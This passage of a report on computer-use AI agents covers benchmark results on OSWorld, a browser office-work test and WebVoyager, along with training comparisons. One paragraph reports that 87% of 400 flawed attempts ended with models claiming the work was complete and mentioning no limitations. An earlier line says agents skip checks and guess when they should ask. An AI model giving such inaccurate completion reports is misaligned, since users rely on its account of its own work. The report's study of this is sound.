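GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by more than 26 points at 150 steps, but the two are level at 500. The 150-step result alone would make Opus 4.7 look much worse at long workflows. Yutori lists no tool setting for Fable 5.1, so the rise from 54.8% for Opus 4.8 to 77.9% for Fable 5.1 may also reflect more than a better model.

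A smaller share of failures now comes from basic operation. *OSWorld 2.0* describes agents that carry out individual actions well but drop stated constraints, miss information that arrives during the task, guess when they should ask, and skip checks. On the longest workflows, completion falls toward zero even when partial credit remains high, though the build-up of small errors described earlier could cause much of that fall.

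### Office work from screenshots

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) separates operating the software from the rest of the task. It tested models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each model received a short brief and some files to edit and save. The model saw screenshots and acted through clicks and keystrokes, with no accessibility tree, extracted document text or direct file access.

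Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and one turn could contain several actions. A program then checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. For example, if the task were to fill in a missing total in a spreadsheet, the program would check that the total is right and that the other cells are unchanged.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These averages include partial credit, so the share of flawless files may be lower. Most of the lost points came from two tasks in which the model had to follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%.

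Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder, for example by removing shortcuts and adding more of whatever had caused failures. None of these attempts produced fair tasks that separated the best models by browser skill.

Artificial Analysis examined the errors of seven models and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Five models (Terra, Sol, Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. A model may therefore click the right cell and type accurately, but enter a number that it misread elsewhere.

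The results with code support this. Artificial Analysis gave the models the same briefs and files, but replaced the browser with tools for running code and viewing images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, presumably because code returns the exact contents of a cell. Attempts also cost less with code than in the browser: $0.087 instead of $0.17 for Terra, and $0.94 instead of $2.90 for Opus 5.5. The command-line agents described earlier did worse than screen agents, but they depended on a fixed set of operations, whereas these models could write their own code.

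Models' reports on their own work had improved much less than their clicking. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with the model reporting that the work was done and mentioning no limitations. The prompt had told models to finish once they believed the work was complete, so many of these reports were probably sincere. A model that misreads 485 as 435 won't detect the error in the finished spreadsheet. This fits the earlier evidence that misread screens cause some false completion reports, and it means better clicking alone won't make the reports reliable.

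Running the task again would catch only some of these errors. Artificial Analysis reports repeated runs for four models, and between 29% and 54% of their losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. A user who compared several runs would find that they agreed on some of the wrong numbers.

### One model with different amounts of training

Interface training can't be credited with the whole change from GPT-4V, which tapped the wrong button on a phone, to models that never misclick in Excel. The newer models also differ in size, vision and reasoning, and they run in better harnesses. A stronger test starts from one model and changes only the training.

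DigiRL comes close to isolating the effect of practice, because it compared the same model, AutoUI, before and after practice, and the way the model operated the phone did not change. AutoUI's success rate on the shopping tasks rose by 49.5 percentage points. The experiment shows that practice can correct many failures on familiar tasks, including failures to recover from mistakes. But AutoUI is a small specialist that had already learned from recordings, so the size of its gain is weak evidence of how much a large chat model would improve.

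Awadallah and colleagues ran another matched comparison with the 9B version of Qwen3.5. They built simulated copies of four WebVoyager sites: Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub and Hugging Face (a site for sharing AI models). They trained one version of the model on a small set of attempts from unrelated websites, and another on the same set plus attempts in the simulated copies. They then tested both on the live sites.

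| Website | Unrelated sites only | Simulated copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The gain carried over even though the copies lacked the live sites' advertisements and changing content. WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per site, so ten points correspond to roughly 17 tasks. The second version also received more training overall, so some of its gain may have come from extra practice of any kind. A fairer control would have received the same amount of extra training on unrelated sites.

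Even the weaker version in this comparison had some interface training, which the researchers considered necessary for it to work in their harness. The result therefore measures the value of more relevant training, but doesn't show how Qwen3.5 would have done without any interface training.

The contrast appears starker on the verified OSWorld leaderboard. With 100 steps, the chat models Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 3.9% and 5.0% of the tasks, while OpenCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B, specialists of the same sizes, completed 34.8% and 45.0%. The leaderboard doesn't list OpenCUA's base models, but if they were these Qwen models, as the sizes suggest, interface training raised the success rate about ninefold.

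Size alone doesn't explain the best results either. In April 2026, the specialist model Holo3-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters, completed 80.4% of the tasks. Kimi K2.6, a general model with a result from the same day, completed 73.1%.

A larger model can gain more from the same training. The three Fara-1.5 models learned from identical data, and their success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose from 57.3% for the 4B model to 63.4% for the 9B and 72.3% for the 27B. When a company trains a bigger model on more interface data, its score reflects both changes. But Awadallah and colleagues found almost no gain from switching on Qwen3.5's built-in thinking for web tasks, possibly because their training had already taught it to produce short, useful reasoning.

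The harness can also supply a skill that the model lacks. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, completed 23.0% of the OSWorld tasks by itself with 100 steps. In a system that added Jedi-7B, a small model trained for grounding, it completed 51.0%. This suggests that o3 could often decide what to do but failed to hit the right control. However, the leaderboard classes the combined system as an agentic framework, so other parts of its harness may account for some of the 28-point gain.

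These comparisons show what a model gains from practice with software, but because none of them varies chat training, they can't show whether chat training had made the model worse at operating software. A chat model that improves after interface training may be unlearning a conversational habit or learning something new, and its score would rise in either case.
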